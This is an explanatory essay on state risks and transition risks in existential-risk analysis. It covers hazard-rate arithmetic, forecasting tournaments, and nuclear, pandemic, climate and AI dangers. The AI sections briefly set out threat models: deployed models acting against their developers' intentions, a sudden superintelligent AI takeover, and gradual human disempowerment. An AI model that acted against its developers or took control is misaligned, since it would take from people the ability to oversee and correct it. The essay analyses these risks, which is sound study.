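# Prioritising existential risks: which need rapid response and which need sustained management

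## Dangerous conditions and dangerous steps: the basic distinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another equally permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), described two cases besides extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and keeps humanity subjugated. A war or plague that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

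Researchers usually sort existential risks by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI), but one can also sort them by how they depend on time. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in a given condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points out that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk arises from passing into a new condition. The usual example is building the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. That particular risk ends when the transition does, whether the outcome is good or bad.

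The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the two kinds "state risks" and "step risks". His comparisons are military. The longer a soldier looks over the parapet, the likelier it is that a sniper will hit him. A minefield is different, because running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. Ord takes up the pair in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* and writes "transition risk" for Bostrom's "step risk"; the meaning is the same. (In climate finance "transition risk" means something else, namely the financial losses that a move away from fossil fuels could cause, for instance when oil and gas reserves lose their value, as Skeptical Science's *Transition risk* explains.)

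Bostrom defines a step risk as belonging to a transition that is necessary or desirable. People may have good reasons to want what a risky technology would make possible, so never taking the step would mean giving that up, whereas nobody wants an asteroid strike. He also writes only that the size of a step risk is *usually* not a simple function of how long the step takes, which allows for steps where haste adds to the danger.

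If technology stopped advancing tomorrow and everything else stayed the same, the risks that kept accumulating would be state risks, and the ones that disappeared would be transition risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of humanity's chances of survival, makes the same distinction. In its state-risk model, the danger depends on the level of technology, while "transitional" risk increases with the rate at which technology develops. Models of a pause in AI development also use this distinction. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard from capability jumps stops when a pause begins, but the hazard from keeping systems at their present capability continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows.

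State risks can be human-made as well as natural. Bostrom gives thermonuclear war as a large one, because its cumulative chance grows the longer the world consists of armed states with no authority above them. According to the EA Forum entry, most existential risk probably comes from transitions, since human-made dangers make up most of the total and tend to be transition risks. That inference is shaky because a large state risk can also be human-made.

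### How risk adds up while a condition lasts

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, defines it per month, but a year or a century is more convenient for most existential risks. The rate is conditional on survival because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so each year's hazard applies only to the possible histories in which humanity has survived until then.

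Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk for that period. On a graph with time along the bottom and the hazard rate up the side, it is the area under the curve. The chance of surviving to time t follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

Here δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the integral is the cumulative risk, and exp is the exponential function. If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Over a thousand years the cumulative risk is 1, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), about 37%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. Adding the annual risks would give 10% and 100% instead. The gap is small over a century but large over a millennium, because by then many of the possible histories have already ended in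 catastrophe.

Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If the hazard rate stays constant forever, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, however small the hazard. If the hazard rate falls quickly enough, cumulative risk stays finite. Suppose the 0.1% hazard rate halved every century. Cumulative risk over all future time would be about 0.144, which leaves an 87% chance that the catastrophe never happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general rule that long-run survival is possible exactly when cumulative risk is finite.

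Ord has used the same arithmetic in reverse to set an upper limit on natural risk. In a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*), he noted that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. A great strength of the argument is that it also covers natural dangers nobody has thought of yet, though it assumes that natural risk has not been rising. It cannot be used to limit estimates of the risk from dangers that are only decades old.

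Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six. If that rate were constant, humanity's chance of survival would halve about every 380 years, and he concludes that the current dangerous era can last only "a handful of centuries". At 1% a century, the chance of survival would halve about every 6,900 years, and he grants that the era could then last much longer.

A single figure per century can mislead, though, because some of the risk may come from a step that happens only once. Ord puts the AI part of his estimate at one in ten. In the same conversation, he explains this as a 50% chance of building something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance of failing to "survive that transition". A good part of the one in six is therefore a transition risk, which does not recur at the same rate in the next century if humanity comes through the transition.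 If the AI tenth belonged wholly to a step that happens once, in this century, and everything else stayed constant, the risk for the following century would be about 7.4%, less than half the original figure, and the halving time would be around 900 years. Those assumptions are crude, since a successful AI transition might lower or raise the other risks, but the forecast clearly depends on which kind of risk went into the total.

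### How risk adds up over steps

If a step carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the danger lies in the step itself, the risk is 5% whether the step takes one year or twenty. The extra nineteen years change the total risk only if people use them to make the step safer or if another danger exists in the meantime. A background hazard of 0.1% a year, for example, would add about two percentage points over twenty years. How long it is worth waiting depends on how the reduction in the step's risk compares with the added background risk.

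Speed does not change the total step risk, because the danger is attached to each unit of progress. Moving twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years. With a state risk, the hazard per year depends only on the level reached, so moving twice as fast reduces the total risk by halving the time spent at each level.

In slides presenting their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put this into one formula. Write A for the level of technology and Ȧ for the speed at which it rises. Leaving policy aside, the hazard rate is

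δ = Ȧ^ζ × f(A)

where f(A) is how dangerous that level of technology is and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to speed. Each unit of progress takes 1/Ȧ units of time, so the risk run per unit of progress is Ȧ^(ζ−1) × f(A). Set ζ at 0 and this becomes f(A)/Ȧ: halving the speed doubles the risk, which is a pure state risk. Set ζ at 1 and the speed disappears from the expression, which is Bostrom's minefield. Values in between give a mixture. Above 1, haste is dangerous in its own right, because experiments run at the same time are riskier than the same experiments run one after another.

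The claim that a step carries the same risk at any speed is therefore an assumption about ζ, which may or may not hold for a given technology. It might come close to holding for a frontier virology laboratory that doubles its output by hiring a second careful team, but not for one that does so by skipping checks.

A single technology can also carry both kinds of risk. Gan splits the danger of losing control of advanced AI into the two. A model in use poses a state risk that grows over time, because it offers repeated opportunities for misuse or for actions against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, and this transition risk grows with the capability gained. If developers slow down, they spread the same gains over more months, which adds to the state risk but changes the transition risk only through whatever safety researchers learn in the extra time.

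In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, unpaced AI development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, with state and step hazard contributing equally. The cumulative risk is ln 4, about 1.39, so each contributes about 0.69. Either alone would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, but humanity has to survive both, and the chance of that is half of a half, or 25%. The 75% is an input chosen to see what follows from it. Gan likewise warns that the figures in his own model rest on judgments of risk and are not estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

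For a series of steps the rule is the same multiplication. If the steps carry risks p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, each given survival of the ones before, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

or, in compact notation, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Ten steps at 5% each come to about 40%. By the fourteenth step the odds of having survived them all are worse than even. No dates appear in the formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the point with a model that the economist Charles Jones called "Russian roulette", in which technological development is a sequence of experiments, each with some chance of disaster. Bringing the whole sequence forward leaves the total unchanged. Stopping before the later experiments does lower it, at the price of whatever they would have brought.

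### Drawing balls from an urn

The best-known picture of such a sequence comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he thinks technology policy has not been especially careful or wise. He adds that we cannot return a ball to the urn, because we cannot "un-invent" a technology.

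Bostrom does not estimate how many black balls there are, and he leaves open whether there are any. If one ball in a thousand were black, in a very large urn, the chance of drawing at least one in a thousand draws would be about 63%, the same as for a thousand years of risk at 0.1% a year. The danger here depends on how many balls people draw, rather than how many years pass, and on how well they have prepared for a black one.

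In that paper he sets the threshold for disaster below extinction, counting any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade. A black ball in his sense therefore need not cause an existential catastrophe, and he treats the stricter version, in which it would, as a separate hypothesis.

The urn also shows that a single risk can involve both a step and a state. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The discovery would have been a single event, but the danger would have lasted for as long as people could get glass and batteries. He describes vulnerabilities as "opening and closing". One opens with the discovery and closes when a protective technology makes the harm containable or when people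 lose the ability to produce the weapon. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

Real nuclear weapons, a gray ball in Bostrom's scheme, posed first a transition risk and then a state risk. Before the first test, some scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, feared that the heat might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans, as Wiblin and colleagues recount from Ord's book. This was a pure transition risk, and it ended when the test went off without igniting anything. The weapons then became a state risk. By Bostrom's account, some 70,000 warheads were ready for use at the peak of the Cold War, and nine countries had nuclear weapons when he wrote. Whether an invention poses a state risk or a transition risk may therefore depend on the date.

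### What "rapid" can mean

It seems natural to respond quickly to state risks and slowly to transition risks. Fitch drew much the same distinction when asking Ord which of the biggest challenges were state risks, "needing to be met as fast as possible", and which were transition risks, "needing to be managed as sustainably as possible".

Ord takes the dangers roughly in order of appearance rather than sorting them into two lists. He starts with natural risks such as asteroids, which have been present throughout humanity's two hundred thousand years. Next come nuclear weapons, which for the first time raised the risk from human action above the natural risk, and then human-induced climate change. Engineered pandemics and AI whose aims conflict with ours are the risks he places in the coming hundred years. He calls the whole era the precipice, and pictures humanity having to get across a narrow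 ledge, with a rock face rising on one side and a drop on the other, rather than standing at a cliff that people can and should back away from.

That image fits both kinds of risk, which may be why Fitch's question got no list in reply. Every hour on the ledge brings some chance of a fall, which is a reason not to linger, but the way off is forward, and each step can go wrong. Fitch's wording also changes. The introduction to the interview contrasts risks to address "as quickly as possible" with risks to address "as carefully as possible", but the question replaces "careful" with "sustainable". Careful work can be finished in a few hours, as in surgery, while sustainable work has to be kept up over time, like tending a lighthouse every night.

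"Fast" has at least three meanings here, and they come apart in practice.

The need to start work soon applies to both state risks and transition risks, often more strongly to transitions, because the preparation has to be finished before the step. If a step is ten years away and its safeguards take fifteen years to build, the work is already late, even though nobody should want to hurry the step. Bostrom gives an extreme case: some inventions could put mass destruction within reach of individuals so suddenly that a worldwide surveillance system would have to be running before anyone made the discovery. Whether such a system would be tolerable is a separate and very contentious question, but milder safeguards also have to be in place before the step they guard against.

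Rapid response can also mean ending an exposure soon. This makes sense for state risks, because the total risk grows the longer the exposure lasts, and it is what Ord has in mind when he writes in *The Precipice* of the need for "decisive steps to end this period of escalating risk". For a transition, it would mean rushing through a dangerous step, which is not always safer. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging a step, because it depends on the particular risk.

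The remaining meaning of rapid response is reacting fast once a disaster has begun, as a fire brigade does. This can help only if there is time between the first signs and the point of no return. A new disease may allow weeks or months for detection, quarantine and vaccines, but the takeoff of a superintelligent AI might not; Bostrom considers cases lasting twenty hours and twenty milliseconds. And since an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, as Ord stressed to Fitch, nobody can learn to respond by failing first. The capacity has to exist beforehand, which means paying people to stand ready for a long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count the ability to detect new diseases, develop vaccines and impose quarantines among the features of a society that lower its hazard rate even before any outbreak.

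A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, but until humanity has left it, somebody has to manage the danger every year. That takes a standing institution, with a permanent mandate, staff and budget. The risks that most deserve a fast exit therefore also seem to need the most patient management, which looks paradoxical.

When the hazard is constant and low, cumulative risk is roughly the hazard rate multiplied by the time, so reducing either lowers the risk. Fifty years at 0.1% a year carry a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. Ending the dangerous condition after twenty-five years, or halving the hazard for all fifty, lowers that to 2.5%, and doing both lowers it to about 1.2%. The choice between them depends on the resources each requires and whether it is possible at all. A permanent vulnerability of the kind Bostrom describes cannot be ended, so we can only lower the hazard.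 If a condition will last for decades, a five-year emergency programme leaves most of the dangerous period uncovered.

The harder case is when the way out of a dangerous condition is itself a dangerous step. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a superintelligent AI with the right aims could end most other existential risks, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. But building it would also be the riskiest step on his list. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make that step safe, but also leaves humanity exposed to the other risks for another year.

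## Sorting the known dangers

We can sort the known dangers by imagining a world where technology stays at today's level but people go on living, trading and quarrelling. State risks are the dangers that would continue in that world. The sorting sometimes depends on what else we hold fixed. For example, a world with today's technology still burns coal, so carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air unless we hold the air fixed too. It makes most sense to hold technology and present habits fixed and let their physical consequences continue, because that is what staying in the same condition means in practice.

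### Hazards older than humanity

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases would continue to threaten us even if the world stopped developing. They have threatened people for as long as humans have existed, so we have a long record to reason from.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use that record to set limits on the total natural risk, giving a fuller version of the survival argument that Ord has made in interviews. They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year and test possible rates against humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, surviving that long is a million times less likely than at a negligible rate (e^(−μ × 200,000) is one in a million when μ is 13.8/200,000, or 0.000069), so they treat anything higher as almost certainly wrong. If they instead rule out every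 rate that makes survival at least ten times less likely, the limit falls to one in 87,000 a year. Applying that second test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated lowers the limit to one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so the record may make the danger look smaller than it is. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find a long history, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this effect with four models of how observers arise. When the decisive step can happen by chance at any time, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step takes billions of years on average. This is because the few lineages that developed science in a very dangerous world would have done so early, and would find a short history. The limits fail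 only if science takes close to 200,000 years and almost never comes sooner. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

The limits also fit what we know of other species. The highest cited estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is equivalent to each species going extinct about once per 560,000 years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

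Asteroids at least a kilometre across have struck Earth about once every 500,000 years, which would mean a one in 5,000 chance per century. But surveys have now tracked about 95% of asteroids that size, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), puts the chance for the coming century at one in 120,000, a figure it takes from Ord. The estimate is lower because we have learned that the known asteroids will not hit soon, and most of the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. Even a one-kilometre impact would probably leave survivors, and in *The Precipice* Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at only about one in a million per century.

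The risk from supervolcanoes is much more uncertain. Published estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million years. At the higher rate, our species would have lived through about a dozen, so most of them cannot have been very likely to kill everyone. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Ord estimates the existential risk from supervolcanoes at about one in 10,000 per century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids.

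Natural disease fits the same category, but modern travel lets new diseases reach places they could never have reached before, so the survival record is a weaker guide to the risk, though it still helps a little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that an annual extinction risk from natural disease above one in 1,000 would mean that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold. Ord estimates the risk at one in 10,000 per century, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. In a frozen world, the risk would continue at the rate set by today's air travel and farming, and that rate may be higher or lower than the one our ancestors faced.

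### Estimates without a long record

Human-made dangers have little or no historical record, so estimates of them rest largely on judgement. Ord's figures are such judgements, and he offers them only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

The most systematic attempt at such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Since nobody could check a forecast about 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant dates, in which participants also predicted what the others would say and earned more the closer they came.

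The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a tournament in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures. The table also includes answers from experts on each danger.

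| Danger | In a frozen world | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts on the danger: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | Continues | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Natural pandemics | Continues | 0.01% | 0.0018% | about 1% together with engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | Continues | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
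| Engineered pandemics | Continues, stops rising | 3.3% | 0.01% | see natural pandemics |
| Climate change | Continues and grows | 0.1% | – | – |
| Advanced AI | Mostly disappears | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | | 16.7% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because Ord's estimates cover about twenty more years and include permanent collapse as well as extinction. Still, he and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, while they differ by a factor of 26 on AI and more than 300 on engineered pandemics. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament were also closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. A danger that has existed for decades leaves some evidence, such as years of peace and crises that nearly led to war. For a transition that has not happened yet, people have to rely on general views about how the world works, which differ a great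 deal.

Four months of argument did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

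There are reasons to distrust both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert sample leaned towards people already concerned about these dangers. Half the experts dropped out. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also noticed that, in a companion survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. The wording probably affects specialists less, but nobody has shown by how much.

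By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This affects the long-range figures because the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk depended partly on AI arriving late. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, they raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace all human labour arrives by 2070. But accuracy on the short-range questions was not linked to any particular view about extinction, so we cannot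 use the scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is as clearly a state risk as asteroid impacts are. Even if nobody built another warhead, the roughly 12,500 that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins count would still exist, and so would the disputes between the countries that own them.

The tournament's forecasts support this. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and dividing the probability added in each period by the period's length in years gives a rough annual average. The results below are for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

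| | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.06% a year | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear war, nuclear experts | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.14% |

Both groups spread the nuclear risk almost evenly over the century, as one would expect for an ongoing danger. They expected very little AI risk before 2030 and much more afterwards, consistent with their view that the transition was some way off.

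Even if the average risk of nuclear war is steady, the risk can be much higher for short periods. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, so a few days may have carried more risk than entire decades before or after. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants in the nuclear forecasts spread the risk evenly over time, while others thought the war in Ukraine had made the early 2020s unusually dangerous.

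Most participants started from a base rate of zero, because no nuclear catastrophe of the required size has happened. Some then applied the statistical "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the annual probability of an event at about 3/n after n years without one. After 77 years, that limit is nearly 4%, which rules out very little. Others counted near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, but some near misses are probably still secret.

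Shulman and Thornley collect other figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* One estimate for war between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year. Another, for wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century at a constant rate. Their own figure for nuclear war is around 3% over the next hundred years, and Ord's for a full-scale war is 5%. More recently, superforecasters surveyed for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gave a 1% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and experts gave about 5%.

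Experts disagree more about whether a nuclear war would end humanity than about whether one will happen. The tournament's nuclear experts thought catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction seven times as likely. The institute says this is because the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, than about the chance of war. Climate modellers also disagree about nuclear winter. One team calculates that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, which would still leave billions alive. Another team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere.

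In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up since his book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. He had kept his original estimate low partly because no known mechanism led from a war with existing arsenals to extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow, perhaps a lot. A state risk can therefore get worse without any new invention. Nuclear weapons also posed a transition risk during the first test in 1945, and a new arms race could take the world through further transitions, such as the introduction of weapons that make it tempting to strike first.

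### Engineered pandemics

Freezing technology would stop the risk of engineered pandemics from growing but would not remove it. Laboratories already hold dangerous pathogens, and some scientists deliberately make pathogens deadlier or more contagious in order to study them. Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid-19, which killed more than 25 million people by his count, escaped from a laboratory. A freeze would stop growth in the number of people who could make something worse. Each advance in biotechnology raises the level of risk, and it stays raised, so engineered pandemics are best described as a state risk with a rising hazard rate.

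Biology mostly produces state risks, but some research would create a transition risk. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. Predators and immune systems might fail to recognise them, so a single release could spread worldwide. No such organism exists, and none would if technology stopped advancing, so the risk comes from taking the step of creating one.

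Estimates vary more for this danger than for any other. Ord gives one in 30 for the century, and a survey at a 2008 conference gave a median of 2% for extinction, while the superforecasters gave one in 10,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite specialists who call extinction by this route extremely unlikely, and Thorstad, who thinks Ord's figure is much too high. The tournament does little to resolve this disagreement. Williams, who wrote up its biological forecasts with the institute, explains that the organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of the main discussion because they feared participants would generate dangerous ideas. They asked about it only in surveys before and after, and only seven biological experts answered the second one.

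There is some historical record of smaller pandemics. The teams usually estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% chance per year of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity, which would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most participants then lowered their estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. The historical record is of little use for estimating the risk from a pathogen designed to evade those defences.

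Ord's 2024 verdict on pandemics was "mixed". Covid vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and machines that sequence all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new pathogen before anyone knows what to look for. But AI is helping people with less training to do dangerous biology.

### Climate change

Climate change is an awkward kind of state risk, because the state itself gets more dangerous the longer it lasts. The danger depends on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated in the air, and most of it stays there for a very long time. Each year of emissions at today's rate would therefore make the danger worse, even if nothing else changed.

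If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the time doubles the cumulative risk. If instead the hazard starts near zero and rises in proportion to the stock of greenhouse gases, and that stock grows by the same amount each year, the hazard after t years is kt for some constant k. The cumulative risk is then kt²/2, so doubling the time quadruples it. Real climate damage may not follow this curve, and tipping points could make it jump. Stopping emissions would also leave the existing stock in place, so the hazard would persist for a long time after emissions ended.

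Ord put the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000 over the century, and thinks it has fallen since. Emissions are now heading between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the direst predictions relied. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. For forty years the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. It is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. Since most of the existential risk comes from extreme warming, the narrower range lowers that risk.

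Ord distinguishes between these two changes. People made the world safer by reducing emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The better estimate of warming, like the asteroid surveys, only showed that the world had always been safer than people feared. Anyone judging whether efforts to reduce a risk are working has to distinguish real reductions in risk from better estimates of it.

Some researchers think the worst cases of climate change have received too little study. In one model cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide could break up certain low clouds, adding another 8°C of warming. They also stress that climate change could make other disasters more likely, or leave societies less able to cope with them. This effect is hard to show in a table of separate dangers, because climate damage would raise the hazard rate of every other state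 risk.

### Advanced AI

Freezing AI at its present level would remove the danger from far more capable systems, though people could still misuse existing ones. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a rough idea of how much difference this would make. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

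On those numbers, about four-fifths of the risk in the rapid scenario comes from the extra progress. The comparison is imperfect, because the slow scenario also includes some progress and the scenarios cover only the years to 2030. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% in the rapid scenario, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI.

In the rapid scenario, the experts' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half the century's risk therefore falls after 2050, which is surprising because AI would have matched the best people at least two decades earlier. If the only danger were in building such systems, most of the risk should have passed by then. The experts seem to expect the danger to continue after the systems are built.

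Hadshar reports a similar pattern from 2022. Superforecasters who assumed human-level AI by 2070 gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they placed two-thirds of the risk at least thirty years after the AI's arrival. The experts gave 6% and 7%, which places nearly all of the risk before 2100. But when the question defined the arrival as a burst of economic growth instead, the experts gave 3% and 5%. The groups were small and answered quickly, so the difference between the experts' answers under the two definitions may be noise.

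One way in which the risk could last is that AI goes the way of nuclear weapons. The first developers get through the transition safely, and then other companies, governments and eventually private groups acquire systems just as dangerous. Each holder might be careful in most years, yet the world would have a new standing hazard for as long as the systems remained available. "AI risk" then needs two numbers, the chance p that the step itself goes wrong and a hazard rate δ for the period afterwards. The chance of coming through both is

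(1 − p) × exp(−δT)

where T is the length of that period. A 5% step followed by a century at 0.05% a year gives a total risk of about 9.6%, split almost equally between the two. A single estimate such as Ord's one in ten does not reveal the split, although the two parts call for different work.

Shulman and Thornley face a related difficulty. They combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war into a 17% chance of global catastrophe within a hundred years, then convert that to 1.85% per decade by assuming a constant rate. But they acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI and biotechnology may lie outside the coming decade.

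Ord did not revise his AI estimate in 2024. He found it reassuring that language models had learned about human values from vast amounts of text and were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world). But he expected people to build agents out of them, which they since have. He was encouraged by growing government attention but worried about the race between the largest technology companies.

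### Transitions with no single moment

All these estimates of AI risk fit most easily with a sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk. In the second, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken the institutions that keep society stable. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

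*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could slowly and permanently lose its influence over its future without any sudden shock, attack or AI rebellion. Economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to steer the institutions they live under. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge may lose out to competitors that do not.

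Under the freezing test, these two accounts describe different kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh's accumulated weaknesses would remain in a frozen world, and shocks would keep arriving, so the danger is a state risk that the transition has been building up, much like the stock of carbon dioxide. Gradual disempowerment is a transition risk, though the transition takes a generation. Freezing AI's capabilities would not stop it, because firms could still replace more workers with the systems already on sale. Freezing AI's use as well would halt it at whatever point it had reached.

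The two-way scheme fits long steps less well. The formula for a series of steps gives each one a chance of catastrophe, but gradual disempowerment may involve no distinct event that could be given a chance. People could pass the point of no return without noticing, and historians might still disagree about the year. Speed also matters more, since institutions might keep their human character if they had fifty years to adapt but not if they had only five. A yearly hazard rate is of little use in these cases, but I would keep the distinction because it still separates harm that continues at today's level from harm that requires further change.

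The forecasts almost entirely leave out slow paths. In the tournament and the 2026 survey, participants estimated the chance of mass death within five years, or of a population below 5,000. A world in which eight billion people had lost all say over their future would count as neither. Surveys of AI researchers do better. In one that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, 2,778 researchers considered extinction and equally bad outcomes together. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance. Their answers don't show how much of the worry concerns slow paths.

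### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that, among risks of similar size, people today should prioritise those that are "soon, sudden, and sharp". These are risks that could strike in the near future, would unfold quickly once they began, and are unlikely to follow smaller disasters of the same kind. He reasons that other people can help with the rest, since later generations can work on later risks, a slow disaster gives the public time to mobilise, and smaller disasters serve as warnings.

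A takeover by a superintelligent AI and an engineered pandemic both fit this description well. Asteroids fit it less well. They are no more likely to strike in this century than in a later one, small impacts are far more common than large ones, and astronomers can often see a large one coming years ahead.

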